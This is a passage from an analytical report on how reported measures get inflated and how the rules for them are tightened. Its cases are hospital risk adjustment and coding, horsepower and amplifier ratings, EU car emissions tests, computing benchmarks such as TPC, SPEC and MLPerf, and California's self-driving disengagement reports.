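Other surgeons then have a reason to do the same. If they all record more risk and the state refits its model to the new data, total predicted deaths will again equal total actual deaths, so surgeons as a group gain nothing. But any surgeon who records risk as before will now look worse, so even a scrupulous one has good reason to record every risk factor the definitions allow.

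Recorded risk rose in New York. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that between 1989 and 1991 the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, and the share recorded as having heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. The patients themselves are unlikely to have changed that much in two years.

About half of the improvement in New York's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery may have come from patients being recorded as sicker. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016), which lists the results of the main studies, reports that the actual death rate fell from 3.52% to 2.78% between 1989 and 1992, a drop of 21%. The rate adjusted for patients' recorded risk fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, a drop of 41%. The use of pooled data suggests that a single model produced the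 adjusted figures for all four years. If so, the expected death rate must have risen by about a third. Had it stayed the same, the adjusted rate would have fallen only to about 3.3%.

Defenders of the programme could reply that the earlier records were incomplete. Before anyone adjusted for lung disease, a surgeon had little reason to record it if it didn't affect the operation. Routine records do omit a lot. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compares hospitals' diagnosis codes with a full review of patients' charts and reports that, for the median risk factor, the codes identified only 53.2% of the patients who had it. That study covered sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but nothing about heart surgery suggests that its earlier records were complete.

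If the reply is right, New York's later figures were better for comparing surgeons within a year, but the fall in those figures over time still exaggerated the improvement. Fuller records make each year's adjustment more accurate, but they also make later years look better than earlier ones.

The sepsis study also shows that errors in identifying who had sepsis distort hospitals' death rates far more than gaps in the recorded risk factors do. When researchers identified sepsis patients by chart review, hospitals' adjusted death rates were nearly the same with coded risk factors as with complete ones (a correlation of 0.91). When they also used codes to identify the patients, the correlation fell to 0.09. This is less of a problem for bypass surgery, where it is clear who had the operation.

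### Did patients benefit?

New York's unadjusted death rate is a better guide to progress because recording more risk factors can't change it. Campanella and colleagues describe a comparison of Medicare patients in which unadjusted deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, and by 19% nationwide. Over the same period, the share of New Yorkers who left the state for the operation fell slightly, from 12.5% to 11.3%, and older patients became more likely to have it in New York. Both trends are evidence against the possibility that surgeons reduced deaths by turning away the riskiest patients.

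Doctors do seem to have been more cautious with another procedure, opening a narrowed artery with a balloon or stent. Another study in the same review found that 0.83% of these patients died in hospital in New York, where reporting was public, compared with 1.54% in Michigan, where it was not. Adjusting for the patients' other illnesses removed the difference, so New York had apparently been treating healthier people. Leivaditis and colleagues likewise conclude that public reporting has modestly improved some outcomes but may also lead surgeons to avoid high-risk cases.

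It is less clear that publication caused the improvement. In Ontario, the adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell by 29% after hospitals began to receive confidential reports, and did not fall further once the reports were public. New York's biggest improvements were among the providers that started with the highest adjusted death rates, whose average fell from 7.12% to 2.77%. Some of these providers had probably just had an unlucky first year and would have improved without any programme.

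### Payment by diagnosis code

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for most stays, based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Adding a code for a complication can raise the payment. Economists call it upcoding when a hospital chooses a code because it pays more. Upcoding is hard to measure because a rise in higher-paying codes could also mean that patients are sicker.

Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used a change in Medicare's payment rules to get around this problem. Many diagnoses had two payment groups, a higher-paying one for patients who had complications or were at least 70, and a lower-paying one for everyone else. In 1988 Medicare stopped using age to assign patients to these groups. The change, which affected 43% of Medicare admissions, widened the gap in pay between the two groups by much more for some diagnoses than for others.

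When the extra payment for complications rose for some diagnoses, hospitals mainly changed how they coded patients. They moved patients into the higher-paid group most often in the diagnoses where the extra payment had grown most, and for-profit hospitals did so more than others. Patients' health had no reason to get worse in just those diagnoses, and there was little sign that hospitals admitted more of these patients or gave them more intensive care.

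Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership*, measured the share of patients with pneumonia and similar infections that different types of hospital placed in the best-paid group. Between 1989 and 1996, this share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained non-profit, 23 at those that remained for-profit, and 37 at those that converted from non-profit to for-profit. Sicker patients could explain some of the rise, but they would have had to arrive mainly at hospitals that had just changed owners.

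Both studies are strong evidence that payment affects coding. But they used payment records rather than patients' charts, so they can't show how many of the extra codes were false. A hospital that hired better coders to find real complications it had been failing to bill for would produce much the same pattern as one that made complications up.

### Telling honest changes from gaming

Honest disagreement should produce errors in both directions and persist when nothing is at stake, as it did among the reviewers in North Carolina. Fuller recording should add conditions that the chart supports, including some that don't affect scores or payments. Gaming should add entries mainly where they raise scores or payments, and many of those entries should look doubtful to an outsider who reads the chart. A hospital is reporting in a flattering way if it chooses the reading of an ambiguous chart that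 makes it look better, and reporting falsely if it records lung disease in a patient with healthy lungs. All of these can happen in the same hospital, and usually only someone with access to the charts can tell them apart.

Incentives don't always lead to gaming. There was no clear sign that doctors diagnosed pneumonia too readily after US hospitals began to publish how quickly they gave antibiotics to patients with it. In a national sample of patients with breathing problems that Campanella and colleagues cite, 10% were diagnosed with pneumonia before publication and 11% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

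In England, a national system alerts hospitals when their death rate for a condition looks unusually high. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that most of the organisations that run hospitals changed their data after an alert about heart attacks or sepsis. On average, these changes raised their relative risk of death by 1% to 5%, which made the hospitals look slightly worse. English hospitals also face yearly audits of their data, which may have discouraged them from making changes that would make them look better.

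An audit's value depends on which records the auditors read. If Connecticut had checked only the infections that hospitals reported, it would have found the four false ones and missed the 25 that hospitals left out. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes how a central body in Massachusetts reviews every heart surgery case with a bad outcome and a sample of the rest. The sample matters because a surgeon can improve a risk-adjusted rate by exaggerating the risks of patients who survive. CDC now gives states step-by-step instructions for checking hospitals' infection reports, most recently in its *2025 NHSN CLABSI External Validation Toolkit* (2026).

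Audits have clearly exposed errors, but there is less evidence that audits prevent them. In North Carolina, where reviewers discussed their disagreements at regular meetings, full agreement rose from 59% in the first half of the year to 72% in the second. Each half included only 32 cultures, so the rise could be due to chance. Connecticut's study covered a single three-month period, so it can't show whether reporting improved afterwards.

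Another option is to take the decision away from the hospital, as Switzerland has begun to do by counting central-line infections with a fully automated system. *First results of a national deployment* (Catho, Toko and colleagues, 2026) reports on the system's use in 2022 and 2023. Such a system can still make mistakes, but not because of an incentive to favour one hospital over another.

US officials have also considered a simpler measure that would count every bloodstream infection that begins in hospital, whatever its source. Infection preventionists would no longer have to decide whether a central line caused the infection, the judgment they disagree on most. But the count would include infections that spread from the lungs or abdomen, so hospitals with sicker patients would have a stronger case for risk adjustment. Risk adjustment would in turn give them a reason to record more risk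 factors.

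## Did standard tests stop inflated ratings of engines, amplifiers and cars?

Product ratings are easier to check than hospital death rates. An engineer can retest the same engine under new rules and see whether its rating changes. If a hospital argues that its death rate is high because its patients were sicker, nobody can send the same patients to another hospital to find out. But manufacturers have as much reason as hospitals to interpret the rules in their own favor, because buyers compare engines by horsepower, amplifiers by watts and cars by fuel use.

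### From gross to net horsepower

Until the early 1970s, American car makers mostly advertised gross horsepower, measured without equipment such as the full exhaust system and the cooling fan. For the 1972 model year, most makers switched to net ratings, measured with that equipment installed, and the advertised figures fell sharply.

The new figures were closer to the power drivers actually got, but the size of the drop doesn't show how much the old figures had misled buyers. At about the same time, makers were lowering their engines' compression so that they could run on low-lead petrol, which reduced their real power. A buyer comparing brochures from 1970 and 1972 couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the new definition of power.

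### Re-rating engines that had not changed

A cleaner comparison came three decades later, when SAE International revised its net-power standard, J1349. According to *Missing horses*, a Forbes article reposted on a car forum, testers before the revision could choose the grade of fuel, adjust the engine's electronic control unit, and leave out accessories such as power steering. The revised standard specified the fuel, the oil and the accessories.

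According to *US Automakers Praised for True Power Numbers* (2006), a summary of a Detroit News story, Toyota then lowered the ratings of all but a few of its 2006 Toyota, Lexus and Scion models by 4 to 20 horsepower, although the engines were the same as the year before. Honda re-tested all its engines, and the ratings of its Acura luxury cars fell by 5 to 12 horsepower, a company spokesman said in *Truth in Horsepower Protocol*, a Wall Street Journal article. A few ratings rose.

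| Model | Earlier rating (hp) | Rating under the revised standard (hp) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry, 3.0-litre V6 | 210 | 190 | −9.5% |
| Lexus LS 430 | 290 | 283 | −2.4% |
| Infiniti FX45 | 315 | 320 | +1.6% |
| Cadillac STS-V | 440 | 469 | +6.6% |

The two increases are weak evidence about the standard. The Infiniti figures compare two model years, so the engine may have changed too. Cadillac's 440-horsepower rating predated the car's launch, according to *New SAE Horsepower Rule Hurts Japanese, Euros*. The Camry figures come from a Wikipedia passage quoted in a forum thread, *Toyota, Honda must fess up to less vroom*, though they fit the range the Detroit News gave for Toyota.

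Toyota's ratings fell although its engines had not changed, so the old test conditions must have accounted for the difference. The Camry's rating fell by nearly 10% and the Lexus's by about 2%, so those conditions had also raised some engines' ratings more than others. Toyota and Honda may have chosen the favourable conditions on purpose, or their engineers may have followed company habits. The old standard allowed those conditions, so the ratings may have been flattering but were not false.

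American makers may also have inflated their ratings, as Japanese makers had, even though news reports at the time said that the American companies were gaining from the new rules. The reported gains were for models that were new for 2006 or had updated engines. Makers did not have to re-rate older engines, and if a company re-rated only its new ones, buyers never saw how far the ratings of its old ones would have fallen.

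An SAE spokesman told Forbes that "the new standard has no ambiguities", but the current version still needs a rule for ambiguous wording.

### Was it the wording or the witness?

SAE revised the wording in August 2004. In April 2005 it issued J2723, the certification procedure that requires an outside witness. General Motors planned to certify all its engines and urged its competitors to do the same, according to *Confusion on SAE rating standards*, a reposted trade article.

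Both reforms were therefore in place by the time most makers re-rated their 2006 models. But a company can lower its own rating by applying the new wording in its own laboratory, without a witness. The cuts at Toyota and Honda are good evidence for the effect of tighter wording but provide almost no evidence about the effect of a witness.

The presence of a witness may have discouraged cheating in ways the published figures don't show. But SAE International has kept certification voluntary, so a maker that expects an embarrassing result can advertise its horsepower without the word "certified". The revision made ratings more consistent and probably lower, at least among makers that re-tested engines already on sale.

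### What a watt meant before 1974

Amplifier makers had a worse reputation. A stereo amplifier's power, in watts, gives buyers an idea of how loudly it can play without distorting the sound. By the 1960s makers were measuring power in so many ways that one amplifier could have several ratings. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, recounts this history in its *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024). The industry had failed since the mid-1950s to agree on one standard that meant something to consumers. Many makers advertised "music power". To work out what an amplifier would deliver in normal use, a buyer had to deduct 10% to 25% from that figure and then halve the result, so an amplifier advertised at 100 watts would deliver about 38 to 45.

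In 1974 the FTC issued a rule for advertising amplifier power. Sellers had to report the power an amplifier could sustain continuously, in watts per channel. They also had to test it in a room at 77°F (25°C) or warmer, so they could not use cooling equipment to reach power levels that would make it overheat in a living room.

But the FTC let sellers choose, within limits, three conditions that strongly affect the result, and required them to disclose their choices.

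| Condition | How it can change the rating | Value fixed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Load: the electrical resistance of the loudspeaker | One amplifier might deliver 215 watts into 8 ohms, 350 into 4 ohms and 550 into 2 ohms | 8 ohms |
| Frequency range: the pitches it must play at full power | A cheap amplifier may reach high power at one middle pitch but not in the bass | 20 Hz to 20 kHz, roughly the range of human hearing |
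| Distortion: how far the sound may depart from the original | One amplifier might deliver 20 watts at 0.5% distortion and 30 watts at 5% | No more than 1%, including noise |

In the FTC's examples, using the easiest load raises an amplifier's power rating by a factor of about 2.6, and using the looser distortion limit raises it by a factor of 1.5. If one amplifier showed both effects in full, its seller could advertise almost four times as many watts without changing the product. The old rule set 8 ohms as the default load, but sellers could use another load if they had designed the amplifier mainly for it.

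### Why disclosure was not enough

The 1974 rule relied on buyers to read the test conditions and allow for them. In 2000 the FTC made this harder by no longer requiring sellers to disclose the three conditions in media advertising, though they still had to do so in brochures and specification sheets.

Twenty years later the FTC asked the public whether it should keep the rule. All but one of the 550 relevant comments supported keeping it, and many people also asked the FTC to set the three test conditions. FTC staff reviewed sellers' advertising and found dozens of cases in which the same equipment had significantly different power ratings. They traced the differences to the test conditions and described manipulation of those conditions as ubiquitous.

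The FTC concluded that disclosure was unlikely to prevent deceptive claims. Most buyers do not know what an ohm is, and even those who do would need complex calculations to convert one seller's rating into another's. The disclosures did help FTC staff, who used specification sheets to work out why ratings differed. Disclosure therefore helped experts recognise flattering figures, but did little to stop sellers from publishing them or buyers from believing them.

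The amended rule took effect in August 2024. Sellers who make power claims must now use the fixed values and label the result "FTC Power Output Rating", and they can't put this rating in a footnote. They may also publish a rating from a different test, but it must be less prominent and carry a statement that the seller did not test it under the FTC standard.

To set the test values, the FTC had to decide which products the standard should suit. It first proposed a distortion limit of 0.1%, a level listeners can't hear. One commenter pointed out that every vacuum-tube amplifier reviewed by the magazine *Stereophile* in the previous ten years would fail. Some people prefer those amplifiers, so the FTC raised the limit to 1%. The higher limit lets more makers publish a rating, but it also lets makers of very low-distortion amplifiers quote more power than they could have at 0.1%.

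The Consumer Technology Association, which represents the industry, opposed the change. It said that most makers of separate amplifiers already used the proposed conditions, and that some other devices were not designed for them. It wanted sellers to be able to choose the load and frequency range, and to measure distortion at a single pitch. The FTC replied that its staff's findings were inconsistent with the claim about separate amplifiers, and that the association had not named any maker that the change would harm. In October 2024 the association petitioned the FTC over the final rule. The Washington Legal Foundation (2024), an advocacy group, criticised retroactive rules in a comment on the petition.

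Since 1974 the FTC had required sellers to run all "associated channels" at full power during the test. The meaning was clear for a stereo, which has two channels, but a home-cinema receiver may have seven. If they share one power supply, the receiver may manage 100 watts from each of two channels but much less from each of seven. In 2010 the FTC advised sellers to run at least the front left and front right channels together, and in 2024 it made this part of the rule. A seller can therefore rate a seven-channel receiver at 100 watts per channel after testing only two, although a buyer might reasonably expect 700 watts in total.

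Two channels may be the right choice, since film soundtracks seldom need every loudspeaker at full volume at once. Others proposed running three channels fully and the rest partially, or five channels at 70%. None offered evidence about how people use these receivers at home, so the FTC kept its existing minimum. Any fixed number of channels would make ratings comparable, but without that evidence the FTC could not show that the ratings described normal use.

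The 1974 rule probably ended the crudest exaggeration, because sellers could no longer advertise only a brief burst of power. Nobody seems to have measured how far inflated ratings fell afterwards, and by 2021 ratings were again inconsistent and flattering because the FTC had let sellers choose three of the test conditions. The effect of the 2024 amendments is harder to judge, but a researcher could look up the same models again and compare their ratings with the staff's findings.

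### A compulsory test that cars passed too easily

European car makers had less freedom than American amplifier sellers, at least on paper. EU law requires them to test every new type of car in a laboratory under a set procedure and to publish its fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. A petrol car emits about 22.8 grams of CO2 per kilometre for every litre it burns per 100 kilometres, so a car that uses 6 litres emits about 137 g/km. The published figures affect sales, taxes in many countries, and whether a maker has to pay a penalty for missing its EU emissions target.

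Until 2017 the procedure was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern was gentle, but much of the opportunity to get flattering results came from how the maker prepared for the test. To set the rollers, the maker let a car coast on a track and measured how quickly air and tyre resistance slowed it. It could choose low-resistance tyres for this and leave off optional equipment that added weight or drag. It could start the test with a full battery, so the engine burned less fuel to charge it. It could then declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the one it had measured.

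*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares cars' official figures with their emissions on the road, using a German website where drivers log the fuel they buy and the distance they drive. Cars first registered in 2001 emitted on average 4% more CO2 on the road than in the official test. For cars first registered in 2016, the gap was about 37%.

The growth of the gap is better evidence of flattering reporting than the size of the gap. A test that is merely too gentle should understate emissions by a similar amount every year. The gap grew as the EU introduced binding targets in 2009, which made low figures more valuable. This suggests that makers were learning to get lower figures from the same test. But some of the growth may have been innocent. For example, systems that switch the engine off at a standstill save more fuel in a test with long stops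 than on a motorway.

The official figures also overstated progress. From 2009 to 2020 the average official emissions of new cars fell by 26%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that emissions on the road fell by only 12%.

### What the new test changed

In 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Technicians now drive a longer, faster cycle, allow for each car's optional equipment and correct for changes in the battery's charge. For cars registered in 2018, the average gap between official and real-world figures was 30% under the NEDC and about 8% under the WLTP. Tighter test conditions removed most of the gap, since both averages cover cars from the same year and better engines or different driving habits can't explain much of the difference.

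It has since started to grow again, but more slowly. In the drivers' logs it rose by just under one percentage point a year, reaching about 12% for cars registered in 2023. Under the NEDC it had risen by about two points a year.

The EU has also added a check on cars that buyers of engines and amplifiers lack. Since 2021, all new cars with engines have carried a meter that records fuel burned and distance driven. Makers and national authorities collect the readings, and the European Environment Agency publishes them. Its latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans registered from 2021 to 2024. National authorities must also test cars already in use to check their official figures, according to a 2024 European Commission report.

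Díaz and colleagues analysed meter readings from about 7.8 million cars. For cars with engines, including hybrids that owners can't plug in, the gap was 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The gap was larger than in the drivers' logs, perhaps because the logs come mainly from private owners. Company cars make up around 60% of new registrations, and earlier research found a larger gap for them. The 2023 figure is less certain because the readings covered only 13% of that year's cars, compared with 42% for 2021.

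Estimates of the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions depend on the data and method. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that in March 2024 the Commission put the gap at 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel cars registered in 2021. Díaz and colleagues put it at about 18% for both types registered that year. They had more data, and analysts have differed over how to convert fuel use into CO2 and which implausible readings to discard.

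The 18% gap matters more to buyers because it differs between brands. From 2021 to 2023, the gap averaged 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. Suppose a Toyota is officially rated at 120 g/km and a Renault at 110. On the road, the Toyota would emit about 131 g/km and the Renault about 139, so a buyer who trusted the official ranking would pick the car that emits more. The difference between brands doesn't prove that Renault games the test, because its customers may drive differently or choose different kinds of car.

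The change of test also gave makers a temporary reason to report worse figures. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from each maker's WLTP results, so a maker with a higher starting figure would get an easier target. With a 15% cut, for example, a maker starting at 120 g/km would have to reach 102, while one starting at 110 would have to reach 93.5. The campaign group Transport & Environment warned of this in *Ending the cheating and collusion* and calculated that raising the laboratory results by 10 g/km would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected from the rules up to 2025.

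The evidence that a better test protocol reduced flattering results is stronger for ordinary combustion-engine cars than for engine horsepower or amplifier watts, because researchers can compare the cars' official figures with results on the road.

### The plug-in hybrid loophole

Plug-in hybrids have both an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. On a full battery they can drive some distance without burning fuel, so their official emissions depend on how often people are supposed to do this. The EU's rules set a "utility factor", the share of driving that it assumes will be on battery power. In simplified form, the calculation is:

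official emissions = (utility factor × emissions on battery) + ((1 − utility factor) × emissions on engine)

Suppose a car emits nothing on battery power and 160 g/km on its engine. With a utility factor of 80%, meaning that 80% of the distance is assumed to be driven on battery power, its official figure is 32 g/km. If its owners drive only 30% of the distance on battery power, it emits 112 g/km, three and a half times as much. Even an honest laboratory test would not correct this, because the error is in the assumption about charging.

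Including plug-in hybrids raises the average gap between official and on-road emissions for all 2021–2023 cars with engines from 18% to 47%. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more on the road than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more.

The gap was wider for plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. Their official emissions averaged 24 g/km, but they emitted 145 g/km on the road, according to Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of the agency's data for 220,000 cars. Ordinary combustion-engine cars emitted 169 g/km. The official figure for plug-in hybrids had fallen by about 15% from the previous year, while their real emissions had risen by 5%. The utility factor may help to explain this because it rises with a car's electric range, so a maker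 that fits a bigger battery gets a lower official figure even if owners never charge it.

These makers are not reporting falsely. They must all use the same formula for the utility factor, and that formula produces ratings that are too low. But they do benefit, because a car that emits 145 g/km counts as 24 towards its maker's target, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

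The EU had planned to correct the assumption in two steps, the first in 2025. The industry campaigned against the second step, and in March 2026 European car makers and suppliers wrote to the Commission's president to ask for a freeze (*Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, 2026). On 28 November, the day before the second step was due, the Commission proposed postponing it until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres (Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026). EU governments or the European Parliament can still object.

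The Commission argues that the delay will give makers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and encourage longer electric ranges. A longer range would let owners drive more on battery power, but a main reason for the gap is that owners charge their cars less often than the formula assumes. Under the frozen factor, makers can lower a car's official emissions by fitting a bigger battery, but not by persuading its owner to charge it more often.

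## Did common rules work where the reporters were rival companies?

Governments write the official tests for cars, although car makers can lobby over them. In computing, rival companies have written common rules themselves and checked one another's results. AI developers would have to do much the same if they agreed on shared metrics without a law. By contrast, California defined the best-known safety measure for self-driving cars and left each company to apply it.

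### Transactions per second

In the early 1980s, banks and shops began to process transactions as customers made them, instead of in batches. A bank with cash machines needed a computer that could handle many withdrawals at once, and computer and database makers competed to show that their products were the fastest. By the mid-1980s, many quoted scores on TP1, a test that began inside IBM and later became public.

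The TP1 test simulated cash-machine withdrawals but left out the network and the pauses while customers typed, so a computer had less to do than in a real bank and scored higher. The test was also poorly defined, and nobody supervised it. Shanley (1998) reports in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that the press and customers put little trust in computer makers' claims, and that makers complained their competitors' figures were ruining everyone's credibility.

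In April 1985 Jim Gray and 24 others anonymously published a better test, DebitCredit, in the trade magazine *Datamation*. It included the network and the users. At least 95% of transactions had to finish in under a second, so a computer couldn't reach a high rate by keeping customers waiting. Faster computers had to serve more users and work with a larger database. Anyone who published a speed also had to publish the price of the whole system, including five years of maintenance.

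Industry experts praised DebitCredit, but misreporting got worse. Makers often left out key requirements to get better scores. These scores were false by DebitCredit's definition, but no organisation had the authority to order a correction. These three years are good evidence that a sound definition does not prevent misreporting if nobody enforces it. But Shanley wrote for the body that later took over the testing, and gives no count of misleading claims before or after.

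### The council's first rules

In August 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to found the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its first test, TPC-A, followed in November 1989 and kept most of DebitCredit. Makers had to report the number of transactions per second and a price-performance figure:

price-performance = price of the whole system ÷ transactions per second

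The first system with a published result, in July 1990, processed 33 transactions per second and cost about $840,000, or $25,500 for each transaction per second. The fastest processed 3,692 per second and cost about $18 million, or $4,873 for each. A maker could still win on speed by building an enormous machine, but buyers could see what the speed cost. Before the council was formed, makers had often quoted only part of the price.

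The council also required a full disclosure report with all the test data, which rivals could search for departures from the rules. It added tests to stop makers from reporting peak speeds that a system couldn't sustain in normal use. Among other things, makers had to show that their systems would not lose completed transactions in a failure.

In other ways TPC-A was easier than DebitCredit. Only 90% of transactions had to finish within the time limit, which was two seconds instead of one. The companies that set these limits would also take the test, but Shanley doesn't say whether that is why they relaxed them.

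Members' commercial interests were more obvious in the second test, TPC-B, which again left out the network and the users. Makers of servers and database software wanted it because it was closer to what they sold. Opponents warned that it would make systems look faster and cheaper, and that people would confuse the two tests because both measured transactions per second. The supporters won, and the council published TPC-B in August 1990. The first result was 103 transactions per second at $4,167 each, about a sixth of the price in the first TPC-A result. The two systems were about a year apart, so the change in test definition can't explain the whole difference in price. But a buyer who missed the last letter of "tpsA" or "tpsB" would not have known that the prices came from different tests.

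Scores also rose faster than real performance. The TPC-A record grew 111-fold, and Shanley concedes that computers had not improved that much. Makers had fixed weaknesses that the test exposed, which may have helped customers, but they had also learned from each other how best to run it. In 1992 the council approved a more realistic test, TPC-C, which models five types of transaction at a wholesaler and scores systems by how many new orders they process a minute. By January 1998 the top score had risen from 54 to 52,871, again partly because makers had become better at running the test.

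### What the definition didn't stop

Makers began complaining about each other's results as soon as the council published them. Over the next few years, the council added rules to deal with each new problem.

| What companies did, or stood accused of doing | Rule the council adopted | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Left out requirements of TP1 or DebitCredit | An official specification, with a full disclosure report for every result | 1989 |
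| Published results that rivals thought broke the specification | A challenge procedure: a technical board investigates, the council votes, and seriously non-compliant results come off the official list | 1990–1991 |
| Advertised valid results in misleading ways | A Fair Use policy, which the council has enforced with retraction orders and fines | June 1991 |
| Built product features mainly to win the test | A ban on "benchmark specials" | September 1993 |
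| Gained publicity from a bad result before anyone could challenge it | Approval of every result by a certified auditor before publication | September and December 1993 |

The last two rules came out of a dispute over Oracle, the database company. In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its software solely to raise its TPC-A scores. Standish said a typical customer wouldn't use the option. Oracle replied that it had followed the specification, and Shanley grants it had some justification. At the time, the rules required commercially available software, which Oracle had used, and did not mention features built for the test.

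The council never decided whether Oracle's option was such a feature. Instead, from June 1994, it banned any product, technology or pricing "whose primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" and which had no corresponding use in the real world. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new wording and withdrew all its results by October. The new rules might have made its scores false, when before they were at worst flattering. The ban depends on a feature's purpose, so someone still has to judge each case.

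The council had also realised challenges came too late. It could remove a result and fine the company, but by then the publicity had already hurt competitors. Shanley describes the auditors as very effective at stopping bad results before publication, although challenges continued. Misleading advertising was harder to stop. In 1998, many journalists and customers still thought the council had not done enough about it, and in September 2009 the council reprimanded Oracle for violating the Fair Use policy.

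### A compiler that recognised the test

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), another industry group, faced a similar problem in 2024. Its SPEC CPU 2017 test measures how fast computers run a set of real programs. The tester first uses a compiler to translate each program's source code into instructions for the processor. A better compiler makes programs run faster, and SPEC's rules allow this if the improvement is widely useful.

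One of the ten programs in the relevant part of the test, xalancbmk, converts documents from one format to another. SPEC ruled that some versions of Intel's compiler used advance knowledge of this program's code and data to speed it up in a way that had "narrow applicability". SPEC cited rule 1.4, which is meant to encourage widely applicable improvements, and said it would no longer publish results that use this optimization. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) quotes the ruling.

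SPEC added a note to each affected result but kept the results in its database as a historical record. ServeTheHome first counted over 2,000 affected results, then raised its estimate to over 2,500 in *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports more than 2,600. Most were for servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors.

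The technology site Phoronix estimated that the optimisation could raise the overall score by about 9%, according to Tom's Hardware. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ten programs' scores, so if the whole gain came from one program, that program must have run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰). ServeTheHome compared a server that used the affected compiler with a newer server that used a later version of the compiler. The newer server had faster processors of nearly the same design and did better on nine of the ten programs, but markedly worse on xalancbmk. The servers came from different makers, but that is unlikely to explain a drop on just one program.

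None of these articles reports a response from Intel. A ServeTheHome reader suggested that engineers may tune a compiler to the test programs without intending to, because they run each new version on the same programs before release. Server makers such as HPE and Dell, whose systems were in the affected results, may not have known what the compiler was doing.

Intel had removed the optimisation by the time SPEC added its notes. The affected versions ran from 2022.0 to 2023.0, so some buyers had probably already used the inflated scores to choose servers. Intel suffered embarrassment and lost the use of one optimisation, but its products remained eligible for testing. In July, SPEC (2026) published a result for a newer Xeon processor and a later Intel compiler.

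### Rivals as reviewers

The industry consortium MLCommons organises MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. A company could get a faster result by switching to a simpler model, even if its hardware was no better. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes two divisions that deal with this. In the closed division, everyone must use the same model as the official reference version, so that results show differences in hardware and software. In the open division, companies may use a different model or retrain the original.

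MLPerf also records whether customers can buy or rent the system. A company may enter a "preview" of a system that is not yet available, but it must later submit the available version. If that version performs worse by more than normal variation, MLPerf marks the preview result as invalid.

Competitors check the results before publication. Under MLPerf's 2024 rules, this takes about four weeks.

1. **Submission.** Companies submit their code and test logs by a common deadline. They then receive a summary of everyone's results.
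2. **Objections.** Each company can inspect all the code and must review at least one other submission. To object, it must cite the offending lines and the rule they break.
3. **Decision.** A committee tries to reach a consensus. If it can't, each company that has submitted results gets one vote.
4. **Correction.** The company fixes the problem. If the committee rejects the fix, it can ask for the result to move to the open division or for the company to withdraw it.
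5. **Publication.** MLCommons publishes all the remaining results at once, along with the code.

MLPerf lets companies vote on objections to their own results, a conflict of interest it accepts because their competitors vote too. The committee can also waive small errors, such as those that change performance by less than 2%, if the company agrees to correct them next time. After publication, any MLCommons member can challenge a result if fixing it would reduce performance by more than 5%. A committee screens the challenge and, if it has merit, appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest.

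The review also reduces differences in how well companies tune their tests. According to slides by Kanter, MLPerf's director, a company can copy a competitor's settings in the training tests and submit again. A company that finds better settings can't keep that advantage to itself, so the final results depend more on the computers.

But the rules do little to stop companies from leaving out bad results. A company can withdraw any or all of its results until the third week of the review, by which time it has seen its competitors' results. The committee's discussions are confidential, and the public never sees the withdrawn results. The published figures may therefore be accurate and comparable but still make a company look better than its full set of results would.

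MLCommons also tries to control how companies advertise their MLPerf results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to point out differences such as division and availability when they compare results, but this still leaves room for favourable descriptions. In *Accelerating Generative AI*, the chipmaker AMD wrote that its open-division results in one round had met all the closed division's requirements. That may be true, but readers had to take AMD's word for it because the company had not entered those results in the closed division. For the September 2026 round, AMD published instructions for reproducing its results, according to its *Posts tagged MLPerf*, so outsiders with the right hardware can check them.

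### When a human takes over the car

From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads to report "disengagements", occasions when the car stops driving itself. For cars with a test driver, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as only the occasions when the company detected a failure of the technology or when safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. Each year, companies had to report the causes and circumstances of their disengagements and how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode.

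According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, Google's first report listed 341 disengagements, 272 in which the technology failed and 69 in which drivers took over for safety reasons. Safety takeovers are harder to define. If a driver brakes because a cyclist wobbles, the car might have stopped safely by itself, so the company has to decide whether safety "required" the takeover.

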